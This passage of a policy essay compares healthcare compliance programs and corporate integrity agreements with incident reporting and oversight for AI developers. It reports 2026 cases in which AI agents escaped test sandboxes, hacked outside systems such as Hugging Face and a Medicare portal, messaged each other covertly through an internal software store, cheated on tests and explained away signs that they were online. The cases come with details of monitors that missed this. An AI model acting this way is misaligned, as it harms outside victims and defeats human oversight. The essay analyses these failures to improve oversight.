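If the agent hadn't deceived its developer, the developer wouldn't have to report the agent's hack of the hospital to the states until the patient died, even if it had known about the hack for a week. In Europe, it would have to report the hack within five days of discovering it.

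Under the EU Code, the developer must also send an update at least every four weeks after its first report, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, with the chain of events, the root cause and the corrections. The paper *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) noted that the EU had not yet explained how to do a root cause analysis.

METR notes that the EU AI Act's definition of covered models excludes those used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. A prototype that a company never intends to release may therefore fall outside the Code, even if it is dangerous.

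### The record of 2026

In all four jurisdictions, a company that doesn't look for incidents can go months without having to report one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems long before anyone at either company noticed.

| Incident | Who found it | When it happened and when the developer knew | When the developer told the victim | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
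| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 11–13 July; 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | 18 June; by 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | Anthropic, reviewing old tests | From April; 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | Anthropic, gathering records for METR | January; August | By September | September |

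### Two missed chances at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes two occasions when staff could have prevented it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but had been using Artifactory, an internal software store, to post messages to each other. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

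On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It also blocked the route they had used and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route.

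OpenAI had preserved the evidence and fixed the fault it found, but it hadn't established why the agents kept trying to get out or made sure that they couldn't get out another way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that in late May an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know how significant this was. A single log of such reports, which OIG expects of any hospital, might have helped OpenAI connect what the team saw in May with the July incident and with the warnings that employees had emailed to executives.

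OpenAI disclosed its role soon after learning of it, though Koch and his co-authors point out that Hugging Face had already announced the breach. The dates OpenAI gave suggest that it failed mainly at detection rather than candor. It didn't learn what its agents had done until a week after the breach ended, and it had missed two chances to stop them before the breach began.

OpenAI gave several causes. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. They rarely gave up, even though 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents also adopted one another's goals.

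OpenAI has since restricted internet access from its research systems, strengthened the sandboxes that isolate its agents, and extended automated monitoring of their written reasoning. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff who were uncertain on 27 June would have had to pause the test. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a test and who decides when to notify a victim.

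OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI used what it learned from that incident to improve it. A fairer test would use an escape that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the agents' behavior. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the two occasions when people at OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the breach.

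### The cases that came out later

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. In another, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader marked some of the second agent's responses correct, so OpenAI may have been training the model to do the same again. OpenAI says that it has improved its grading, blocked live internet access during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

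Outsiders found some incidents first. A group of researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German wiki about programming. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The owner of a hijacked wiki needs to know about it even if the same thing has happened to other websites, though the similarity might justify a shorter public report.

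The Medicare breach shows what can go wrong even after a company decides to tell the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of the documents released in Australia's parliament. They show that an agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then hacked the Medicare statistics portal and read parts of its program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

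OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare portal breach by 12 August but took another 29 days to tell the government. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Government staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

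An American clinic could have taken 29 days to return an overpayment and still been well within the law. But OpenAI's schedule was far too slow for a security flaw, because other attackers could have exploited the same flaw. A developer should send the victim a short warning as soon as it has good evidence of a break-in, and phone the victim if nobody replies that day.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

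OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data.

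Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to behave as intended.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers reran parts of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, this time with clearer evidence that the setting was real. The model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away signs that they were on the real internet. It said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It found no single root cause for the behavior in the models' training.

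The first search had also missed a set of runs, so the fourth incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. This is a good reason to check investigations as well as corrections. If Anthropic had ended its investigation in July, it would have fixed the internet connection without addressing the models' behavior.

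Anthropic has since added monitors that can block dangerous actions as they happen, hardened its test environments and set security requirements for outside testing firms. Its tests of these corrections had mixed results. In a replica of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved in such tests about 30 percent of the time. The blocking monitors reliably caught this behavior. But a separate monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated.

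METR is investigating all four incidents. Anthropic gave METR access to records from outside the incident period and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. This is a broader remit than OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face review.

### Lawsuits and attackers

Company lawyers have good reason to worry about this much openness. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer fraud law. Scripps News reported that the state followed with its own lawsuit in November. A plaintiff's lawyer could use OpenAI's admission that staff let the test continue on 27 June against the company. Attackers can also use published details to learn a technique or find a system that its owner hasn't repaired.

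Hiding a failure doesn't protect an organization once the victim finds out, and there is some evidence from hospitals that candor can reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. A 2010 study found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. The study only compared lawsuits before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed, and the offers of money probably mattered as much as the honesty.

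Delaying publication addresses most of the concern about helping attackers. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. A developer can do the same, as long as it tells the victim and the software maker immediately.

Confidential reporting lowers the risk that an incident report will lead to lawsuits. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without company names. Companies seem willing to share some incidents confidentially. The database *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies contributed anonymously in early 2026. It also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

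Since 1976, pilots and others in aviation have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A 2005 federal law similarly keeps most of what hospitals send to registered patient safety organizations out of court, though a patient's lawyer can still obtain the patient's chart.

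The aviation system excludes crimes and accidents, and an AI database should likewise exclude break-ins that affect outsiders. The database would be most useful for near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails. If OpenAI had shared what its team saw in late May, Anthropic might have checked two months earlier whether its own tests had internet access.

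## Measuring whether a compliance program works

A developer that looks hard for near misses and reports them will seem more accident-prone than one that doesn't look. Every other part of a compliance program has a similar measurement problem. This is one reason healthcare, after almost thirty years with the seven elements, still has little firm evidence on how well they prevent violations.

### Why the numbers mislead

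Like the number of hotline reports, the number of violations a company detects can rise because more violations occur or because the company catches a larger share of them. Suppose a hospital's coders make 1,000 billing errors a year and its auditors catch 10 percent of them, or 100. The hospital then trains the coders, who make only 600 errors the next year, and hires better auditors, who catch 30 percent. It now records 180 errors, 80 percent more than the year before, even though the program has become better at both preventing and detecting them.

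Comparing companies is also unreliable, because companies choose their own programs. Well-run companies may have both better programs, such as hotlines and internal audits, and fewer violations, which would make the programs look more effective than they are. Companies in trouble with regulators may set up the same programs to placate them, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

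Many companies therefore measure activity, such as training completed, calls received and audits held. These figures can show that a program isn't running at all, since a hospital that held no audits can't have found any problems through them. But only outcomes, such as error rates, harm to patients and repeat violations, can show whether the activity did any good. Regulators also measure activity in place of outcomes. OMIG, New York's Medicaid inspector general, reported 25,000 visits to its compliance publications in its *2015 Annual Report*, but that count doesn't show whether any visitor corrected a bill.

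### Studies of whole programs

In the late 1990s members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, whether hospital compliance programs worked. GAO's report, *Early Evidence of Compliance Program Effectiveness Is Inconclusive* (1999), drew on interviews with 25 hospitals and affiliated providers that had programs or were setting them up. GAO could not tell whether the programs had reduced improper Medicare payments, because nobody had figures from before the programs began or from similar hospitals without one. The programs were also new. Only five of the 25 providers had put every part in place, and 17 had never audited whether staff followed the program.

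GAO considered substitute measures, including hospitals' refunds to Medicare. Federal officials expected refunds to rise at first, as hospitals found more errors, and to fall later, as they made fewer. Either trend could therefore be a sign that a program was working, but refunds could also rise because billing had worsened or fall because auditors had stopped looking for errors. One home health agency returned $2.7 million that it said its compliance program had uncovered, which is decent evidence that a program can find errors but little evidence that it prevents them.

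Almost all the hospitals believed their programs would reduce their legal liability, and most thought the benefits exceeded the costs. Of the hospitals that could estimate their direct costs, all but one put them at less than 1 percent of patient revenue. Staff time could cost much more. One hospital spent about $2 per employee to present its training and $25 per employee for the time spent listening to it.

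OIG objected to GAO's title, citing the hospitals' confidence and a fall in its own estimate of improper payments from $10.6 billion to $7.7 billion in a year. But it conceded that it had no evidence that compliance programs had caused the fall. On this evidence, GAO was right to keep the title.

Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers published a more direct test in 2002, using companies' violations of federal workplace safety rules. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) reports that the ethics programs they studied closely matched the sentencing guidelines' list and had no effect on violations. The only robust link was that companies with more of the recommended elements had more willful and repeat violations, the kinds most likely to involve managers. McKendall and her colleagues speculated that some companies were using their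 programs to hide management's part in deliberate violations or to reduce their liability.

That explanation is possible, but a company caught in willful violations has a strong reason to expand its program, which would produce the same link. An ethics program that deals mostly with bribes and conflicts of interest may also have little influence on whether a factory guards its machines. And the study didn't test whether a specific person was in charge of the program, so it can't show whether OIG's compliance officer makes a difference. The only other factor in the study that mattered was financial performance, as companies with declining profits had more violations.

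Krawiec found only two other large studies testing the guidelines' assumptions, and neither found that the programs deterred crime. M. Cash Mathews compared codes of conduct at 485 corporations with the actions four federal agencies took against them from 1973 through 1980, and found little relationship. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (1997), by McKendall and John Wagner, examined 80 industrial companies. Companies in less profitable industries had more serious environmental violations, while a company's ethical climate mattered only in combination with other factors. All three studies counted violations that regulators detected, so a program that helped expose violations could have looked useless or harmful.

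Bunks (2021), a later dissertation on 37 enforcement actions over healthcare compliance, found that the companies' social responsibility scores rose significantly. But these scores are an imperfect measure of compliance, because a company can raise its score by adopting new policies even if it doesn't commit fewer violations.

### Audits of mandatory programs

When the law requires every company to have a compliance program, researchers don't have to worry that only careful companies set one up. The law has required private insurers that offer Medicare drug coverage to have one since that coverage began in 2006. To qualify, each insurer had to attest that its compliance plan covered OIG's seven elements and an eighth, a plan to fight fraud.

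The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Prescription Drug Plan Sponsors' Compliance Plans* (2006) found that all 79 insurers had a compliance plan, but 72 of the plans did not meet at least one of 17 specific requirements. Many of the gaps concerned the compliance officer and committee, or monitoring and auditing. Some plans repeated the government's wording without explaining how the insurer would carry out the requirements.

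The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, was slow to check whether insurers followed their compliance plans. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audits of Medicare Prescription Drug Plan Sponsors* counted no completed audits of these plans from 2006 through 2009, although CMS told GAO that it had completed 16 reviews of documents. GAO's *Medicare Part D* (2011) reports that auditors visited 33 of the 290 companies in 2010, where they read files and interviewed compliance officers and committee members. By December, CMS had issued five sanctions on marketing and enrollment and moved to terminate one contract, partly because of failures in compliance programs. CMS had chosen companies it considered risky, so these figures don't show how often compliance programs fail across the industry.

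CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, which covers 39 audits of 36 companies, found that some insurers still fail at the basic task of tracking and correcting compliance problems. In one example, a contractor misread the rules and notified patients late, and the insurer's routine monitoring didn't catch the error. CMS cautions against drawing conclusions about the whole industry from these audits.

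The next year, a dispute over a government contract reduced the number of audits CMS could do. In one audit, it tried a new method, which its *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* describes. Auditors had previously reviewed the compliance program separately. This time they interviewed the compliance officer before and after examining the insurer's operations, and included the officer in discussions of each problem as it came up. They could then ask whether the program had already noticed the problem and what anyone had done about it. Reviewing written policies wouldn't answer those questions, though one pilot can't show that the new method is better. In its summary of the year, CMS attributes many failures to operational breakdowns rather than misunderstood policy. At one insurer, for example, weekend processing of eligibility files temporarily cut off patients'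 coverage, which training on the coverage rules wouldn't have prevented.

New York requires Medicaid providers to run compliance programs with seven elements much like OIG's, and its inspector general grades them. According to Garfunkel Wild's *2024 Work Plan Webinar* (2024), reviewers score each question for each month and average the results. Providers need an average of at least 60 percent, and those that fall short can face a penalty of up to $5,000 a month. An average can hide a serious gap. If all seven elements counted equally, a provider with full marks on six and zero on auditing would pass with 86 percent.

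The state has made its reviews more demanding. According to the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, reviews begun after 1 July 2025 cover 12 months instead of three, which makes it harder for a provider to tidy up just before a review. The inspector general plans about 200 reviews in 2026 (Cantor (2026), in *New York State OMIG releases 2026 Work Plan*). But the Empire Center, a think tank, found that the number of the inspector general's audits fell by 62 percent from 2019 to 2024, while the money recovered fell by 27 percent after inflation. Because audits also fell, the drop in recoveries doesn't show that providers were billing more honestly.

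### Programs that exist on paper

Krawiec calls a program that changes little besides appearances "cosmetic compliance". Courts and regulators reward companies for effective programs but have trouble judging effectiveness, so they look for visible signs, such as a code of conduct and a training course. A company that profits from breaking the law can copy those signs and earn leniency. Honest companies then buy the same things, whether or not they work, because they fear harsher treatment without them. Krawiec cites interviews by Mark Schwartz in which 57 employees at four large Canadian companies couldn't give specific examples of the ethics code changing their behavior.

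Jüttner (2021), in *Corporate Compliance and Business Ethics between Claim and Reality*, complains that scandals continue at companies with certified, audited and even award-winning programs. This is weaker evidence against these programs than it sounds, because a scandal at one company doesn't show how many violations its program prevented. Hospitals with good infection control still have infections.

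In 1999, the management researchers Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran distinguished integrated programs, which are part of managers' daily decisions, from "decoupled" ones, which a company can run without changing how anyone works. They argued that outside pressure tends to produce the decoupled kind, while executives' own commitment can produce either. They surveyed large American companies and found that most had favored the cheaper and possibly symbolic measures. An AI developer with a decoupled program might have a safety policy and a committee but a launch schedule that leaves no time for safety tests. One with an integrated program might use release software that blocks a model's release until someone has entered the test results and the required approvals.

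Defenders of compliance programs can reply that integrated programs do better. *Managing ethics and legal compliance* (Treviño 1999) surveyed employees at six large American companies and found that programs worked best where leaders cared about ethics, treated staff fairly and rewarded good conduct, and where the company's actions matched its policies. Employees' belief that the program existed only to protect top management from blame was among the most harmful factors. Weaver and Treviño's *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* (1999), a study of one large financial company, linked employees' belief that its program affirmed ethical values to seven outcomes in their attitudes and behavior. ECI, an ethics association, claims in *State of Ethics in Large Companies* that large companies with effective programs have half as many rule violations as those without.

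These studies rely heavily on what employees say, and an employee who likes her company may speak well of both its program and her colleagues' conduct. The ethics association's figure has a further problem because the Ethics Research Center's *The State of Ethics in Large Companies* (2015) appears to define an effective program partly by whether the company avoids rewarding questionable practices and whether employees are prepared to deal with misconduct. Companies that meet this definition would probably have fewer violations even if their programs did nothing.

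Still, the reply is plausible, and it also fits the discouraging studies, which mostly checked whether a company had each element. If most companies had decoupled programs, such studies would find little effect even if integrated programs worked well.

### A scorecard for an AI developer

A developer's board could track one activity measure and one outcome measure for each element. It should also expect the company to game them.

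| Element | Activity measure | Outcome measure | How the company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Share of safety promises with a named owner and a specific check | Share of releases that kept every promise, according to the outside auditor | Make the promises too vague to break |
| Leadership and oversight | Private meetings between the compliance officer and the board committee | Days from when staff learn of a serious problem to when the committee hears of it | Call the problem minor until after the launch |
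| Training | Share of staff who finished the course | Share of testing teams that report a planted ambiguous result | Tip off the teams |
| Lines of communication | Number of concerns received | Share of the problems auditors find that staff had already reported | File reports just before an audit |
| Enforcing standards | Number of disciplinary cases decided | Share of violators who break a rule again within two years, by rank | Record executives' violations as approved exceptions |
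| Risk assessment, auditing and monitoring | Share of planned audits completed | Share of serious incidents that the company found before outsiders did | Count trivial internal findings as serious |
| Responding to offenses | Share of fixes completed on time | Share of failures that happen again within a year | Define each failure so narrowly that nothing counts as a repeat |

The last row would have mattered at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents escaped a test environment again days after the company had closed the first route. It would be better to count every such escape as the same failure, whatever route the agents took, because a narrower definition would count two separate failures, each with a completed fix.

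The board committee should set the definitions before the year begins, and the outside auditor should recalculate a few of the figures from the original records. The committee should review the seven rows separately rather than average them, so that good training figures can't offset missing audits. Tying executives' bonuses directly to the scores would be unwise because the executives control much of the data. The scorecard can't replace a review of whether the safety framework is adequate.

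### When reported concerns double

Suppose a developer does 10,000 test runs of its AI agents each year. Last year staff reported 40 runs in which someone broke a safety rule, for example by leaving a monitor off. This year they report 80, and investigators confirm all of them. The head of research says the program is encouraging people to speak up, but a director worries that the teams have become careless.

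Unlike the number of reports, a random audit can settle the argument. Each year auditors pick 1,000 of the 10,000 runs at random and check each one in the same way, whether or not anyone has complained about it.

| | Last year | This year, if the program improved | This year, if conduct worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation that staff reported | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Violations in the random 1,000 runs | 40 | 20 | 80 |
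| Estimated violations in all 10,000 runs | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| Of the violations auditors found, how many staff had already reported | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Typical delay before staff reported | 20 days | 5 days | 20 days |
| Repeats of a problem the company said it had fixed | 10 | 3 | 25 |

In the first scenario, violations halved and staff became four times as likely to report each one. In the second, violations doubled and staff were no more likely to report each one than before.

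The auditors need a large enough sample. If they had checked only 100 runs each year, they might have found four violations last year and two this year, a difference that could easily be luck. They also have to keep their methods the same, because a better search would find more violations even if conduct hadn't changed. If they improve the search, they can apply it to some of last year's runs too. And they need to know how many runs the teams did. If the number had doubled to 20,000, 80 reports would be the same rate as before.

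The head of research and the director could also both be right. Suppose the auditors find 60 violations in their 1,000 runs, which suggests about 600 in total. Staff reported 80 of those, or 13 percent, up from 10 percent. Staff have become slightly more willing to report violations, while the teams have become much more careless. The committee should then keep the reporting system as it is and find out why people are breaking the rules.

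These totals don't measure how serious each violation was. Eight hundred late signatures would be less serious than 200 violations that included an agent nearly reaching a hospital's computers. The committee should therefore read the worst reports individually, even in a year when every measure improved.

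## Programs imposed by the government after wrongdoing

Unlike a board committee, OIG can bar a company from Medicare, and it uses that threat to impose compliance programs on healthcare companies that settle fraud allegations. These programs, set out in corporate integrity agreements, show what the seven elements achieve when a company is forced to adopt them.

### From settlement to expiry

An agreement usually accompanies a civil settlement in which the company pays without admitting wrongdoing. HHS OIG signed a typical agreement with the healthcare company Modern Nuclear in April 2026.

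| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 April 2026 | The agreement takes effect. |
| By 9 July 2026 (90 days) | The company appoints a compliance officer and committee, hires the independent review organization and a compliance expert for the board, writes its policies and training plan, and sets up a risk assessment process and a channel for reporting concerns. |
| By 8 August 2026 (120 days) | The company sends OIG a report on all of this, and the chief executive and compliance officer certify it. |
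| By early June each year, from 2027 | The company sends an annual report with the reviewer's findings, its audits, the concerns staff raised and the money it repaid. |
| By April 2030 | The board approves a plan for the compliance program after the agreement ends. |
| April 2031 | The five years end, but OIG can inspect and penalize the company until at least 120 days after it receives the last annual report. |

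At least one board member must be independent. Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG’s New CIA Template* (2026) notes that this 2026 requirement ends the all-insider boards common at privately held companies. Each year, every director must also sign a resolution stating that, after reasonable inquiry, the board believes the program is effective. If the directors can't sign, they must explain why and what they are doing about it.

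The company must report some events to OIG within 30 days instead of waiting for the annual report. These "reportable events" include a probable violation of healthcare law, the employment of someone OIG has excluded, and bankruptcy. For a probable violation, the company has to name the people involved, give the root cause and describe the correction. The 30 days begin when the company determines that the event has happened, so a slow investigation delays the report.

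Besides reading these reports, OIG can visit without warning, copy records and interview any employee who agrees, with or without a company representative in the room.

If Modern Nuclear misses a duty, HHS-OIG can charge it up to $2,500 a day, and up to $50,000 for a false certification. In a case about a group of companies that failed to repay Medicare and Medicaid on time, an appeals board ruled that daily penalties run separately for each late repayment, according to HHS-OIG. At Modern Nuclear's rate, ten late repayments could cost up to $25,000 a day.

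For a material breach, OIG can exclude the company for up to five years. Material breaches include lying to OIG, hiding a reportable event and repeating a failure that OIG has already penalized. The company has 20 days to respond and can appeal within the health department, but it gives up the right to go to court. On appeal, the company has to prove that it complied, whereas the government has the burden of proof in an ordinary fraud case.

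### How many there are and what they cost

HHS-OIG's *OIG Corporate Integrity Agreements* had 339 entries in September 2026, but these include closed agreements and companies that refused to sign. Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review* counts 28 new agreements in 2022, 19 in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Most last five years, so roughly 100 are probably in force, including this year's. One of the newest, with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, took effect on 5 November, according to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*.

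Reliable cost figures for imposed programs are hard to find. BRG's *Compliance Programs, Corporate Integrity Agreements, Independent Review Organizations, and Board Experts* (2026), a presentation by consultants and compliance officers, describes a material increase in the staff, money and technology a company needs, but gives no dollar amount.

A company that refuses an agreement goes on a public "heightened scrutiny" list for ten years, and OIG may audit or investigate it. Bass, Berry & Sims report that some large corporations, health systems and academic medical centers have chosen the list, though its practical consequences remain unclear. Those organizations apparently expect an agreement to be more burdensome than the added scrutiny. In 2025, three companies refused agreements and OIG signed 15.

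### Fifteen nursing home companies

Since 2000, OIG has also made agreements with nursing home companies over poor care. These are a closer precedent for AI safety than billing agreements. OIG chooses an independent monitor, and the company pays them and gives them nearly unrestricted access to its homes, staff and records.

HHS-OIG's *Nursing Home Corporations Under Quality of Care Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2009) examined all 15 companies that had been under such an agreement for at least a year by December 2006. Together they ran 1,104 homes. The evaluators read the companies' policies and complaint logs, interviewed executives and monitors, and reviewed 168 monitoring reports. They found 611 recommendations or concerns in those reports and could trace what happened to 485.

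The companies had acted on 75 percent of the monitors' 485 recommendations. Another 18 percent never came up again, so the monitors assumed the companies had dealt with them. The monitors had to repeat the other 6 percent. Three companies resisted at first. The owners of one home tried to replace their monitor, another company refused to pay its monitor, and a third took ten months to sign its monitoring contract. All three cooperated after OIG intervened, which in two cases included imposing financial penalties.

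The companies made considerable changes at their headquarters. Nine extended their existing compliance programs, which had dealt mainly with matters such as finance, to cover patient care. The other six created new programs.

Change was less consistent in the homes themselves. One administrator who disagreed with the new procedures kept the manuals in her car. The evaluators also asked 407 homes for their quality committees' minutes. At five of the six larger chains they could assess, fewer than 10 percent of homes consistently recorded a search for the root causes of problems, though some homes may have done more than they wrote down.

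OIG couldn't say whether residents received better care. It had figures on falls, bedsores, infections and much else, but decided not to draw conclusions because the industry had no agreed benchmark for good care. It seems to have given up too easily, since even without a benchmark it could have checked whether falls declined faster in these homes than in similar homes elsewhere. The executives' praise for their agreements is weak evidence because they were talking to the agency that could exclude their companies.

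### Companies that broke their agreements

In May 2026 the Department of Justice's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M* announced the latest serious failure. Oglethorpe, which runs psychiatric hospitals, had signed an agreement in January 2021. Its own consultants then found that Medicare had paid for inpatients who didn't qualify for inpatient care. The government alleged that the company and its executives knowingly kept the money. Four former employees, including a nurse and the former chief fiscal officer, exposed this through a qui tam suit. The company, its founder and two other executives accepted a ten-year exclusion, with no finding of liability.

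Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) compares the case with the 2014 exclusion of CSHM, which managed the Small Smiles chain of children's dental clinics. The table lists CSHM alongside four other well-known failures.

| Company | Agreement | What went wrong | Consequence | Element that broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, drugmaker | 2002, then 2004 | It promoted the painkiller Bextra and other drugs for unapproved uses. | $2.3 billion and a third agreement, 2009 | Enforcing standards: sales managers took part |
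| Tenet, hospital chain | 2006, after a $900 million settlement | From 2000 to 2013, hospitals paid kickbacks to clinics that sent them pregnant patients. | $513 million, 2016 | Auditing: service contracts disguised the payments |
| Purdue, opioid maker | 2007–2012 | From 2007 to 2017 it misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep opioids off the black market. It also paid kickbacks to prescribers. | Guilty plea and $8.3 billion in penalties and claims, 2020; the bankrupt company could pay only a fraction | Responding to offenses: it kept marketing to suspect prescribers |
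| Kindred, healthcare provider | Inherited with a hospice business it bought in 2015 | It billed for hospice patients who didn't qualify. | $3.1 million penalty, 2016 | Responding to offenses: audits found the errors and managers didn't fix them |
| CSHM, dental manager | 2010, after a $24 million settlement | It failed to report poor care or keep required logs. | Exclusion for at least five years, 2014 | Leadership and oversight: the compliance officer's certifications were false |

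Pfizer's 2002 agreement followed a $49 million settlement over drug prices. Its 2004 agreement came with a $430 million settlement over the epilepsy drug Neurontin. Warner-Lambert had promoted Neurontin illegally, largely before Pfizer bought the company in 2000, so that settlement doesn't show that the 2002 agreement failed. The Bextra case is much stronger evidence of failure, because the illegal promotion continued for about a year after Pfizer signed the 2004 agreement, which dealt directly with how it promoted drugs.

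Kindred's penalty was the largest OIG had imposed for violating an agreement, though it equaled only about four hours of the company's revenue. Part of the system did work. Audits that the agreement required had found the billing errors, and OIG's unannounced visits confirmed that they were continuing.

### What repeat offenders can show

These cases show that agreements can fail, but not how often they fail or whether the companies would have behaved worse without them. Companies enter these agreements because of suspected wrongdoing, so they are more likely than other companies to offend afterward. They are also more likely to be caught, because outside reviewers and OIG monitor them.

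Suppose that 100 companies sign agreements and 100 similar companies don't. Thirty of the signers offend again, and the government catches 24. Fifty of the others offend again, and it catches 20. The agreements have cut repeat offending by 40 percent, but a reporter who counted only the companies caught would conclude that they had slightly increased it.

A fair comparison would need similar companies and equal scrutiny. OIG doesn't ask for an agreement in every case, so among borderline cases it could choose at random which companies to ask. The same auditors could then check a random sample of claims from both groups for ten years, counting violations by the date they happened because investigations often take years. Companies that refused agreements would make a poor comparison group, since there are few of them and they may differ from the companies that signed.

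Even a simpler study is difficult because HHS-OIG removes each agreement from its website ten years after the effective date, according to its *About Corporate Integrity Agreements*. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patients' rights group, looked into a healthcare owner who had signed an agreement in 2006 and couldn't find out whether he had complied with it.

### Why agreements break, and whether AI agreements would

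Most of an agreement's terms are based on the assumption that a company's leaders will comply once they have the right staff and procedures. That assumption fails when the leaders profit from the violation. Training and a better hotline would have done little at Oglethorpe, where a consultant could find the overpayments but, the government alleges, the people with the power to return them chose not to.

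An AI developer's executives are less likely to want the violation itself. Nobody at OpenAI gained from its agents breaking into Hugging Face. But a developer can gain a lot by skipping the checks that would prevent a break-in, and OpenAI executives reportedly pressed for faster testing when staff raised concerns. An agreement with a developer would therefore need to control its launch schedule as well as its safety department.

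A $50,000 penalty or the risk of prosecution may deter false certifications like those CSHM's compliance officer made, but an AI executive could sign a false certification in good faith. If OpenAI's head of research had certified on 15 July that no agent had entered an outside system, the statement would have been wrong, but the company didn't learn of the Hugging Face breach until 20 July. In a useful certification, the executive would state what the company had searched, over what dates and with what tools, so that a monitor could repeat part of the search.

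Monitors can also miss what a company doesn't show them. Tenet's hospitals had contracts with the clinics for services such as translation, so a reviewer who checked only the paperwork could have found nothing wrong. OIG's current agreements require the company to keep logs showing that people did the work it paid for, and to audit those logs every year. A monitor at an AI developer would similarly need the agents' original logs, not a summary or selected dates, such as the single week OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine.

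The hardest problem is that some companies are too important to exclude. Federal law generally requires OIG to exclude a company convicted of healthcare fraud, but patients depended on Pfizer's drugs. In 2009 a Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty in place of the parent company, and CNN later reported that the subsidiary was a shell company that had never sold a pill. Lewis Morris, then OIG's chief counsel, told CNN that the government had to ask whether excluding a company would harm patients. In Purdue's 2007 case, an affiliate likewise pleaded guilty, which left the main company free to sell OxyContin to federal programs. OIG did exclude CSHM and Oglethorpe, whose patients could more easily go elsewhere.

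A leading AI developer would be closer to Pfizer. Millions of people and many businesses use its models, government agencies may be among its customers, and officials may worry that a shutdown would help foreign competitors. The company's lawyers would know this, so a threat to shut the company down would not be very credible.

A narrower penalty would be easier to carry out. OIG can exclude one nursing home and let the rest of the chain stay open. A regulator could likewise stop a developer from running hacking tests, giving agents internet access or releasing its next model, while letting customers keep using the current one.

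### Who could impose one on an AI developer

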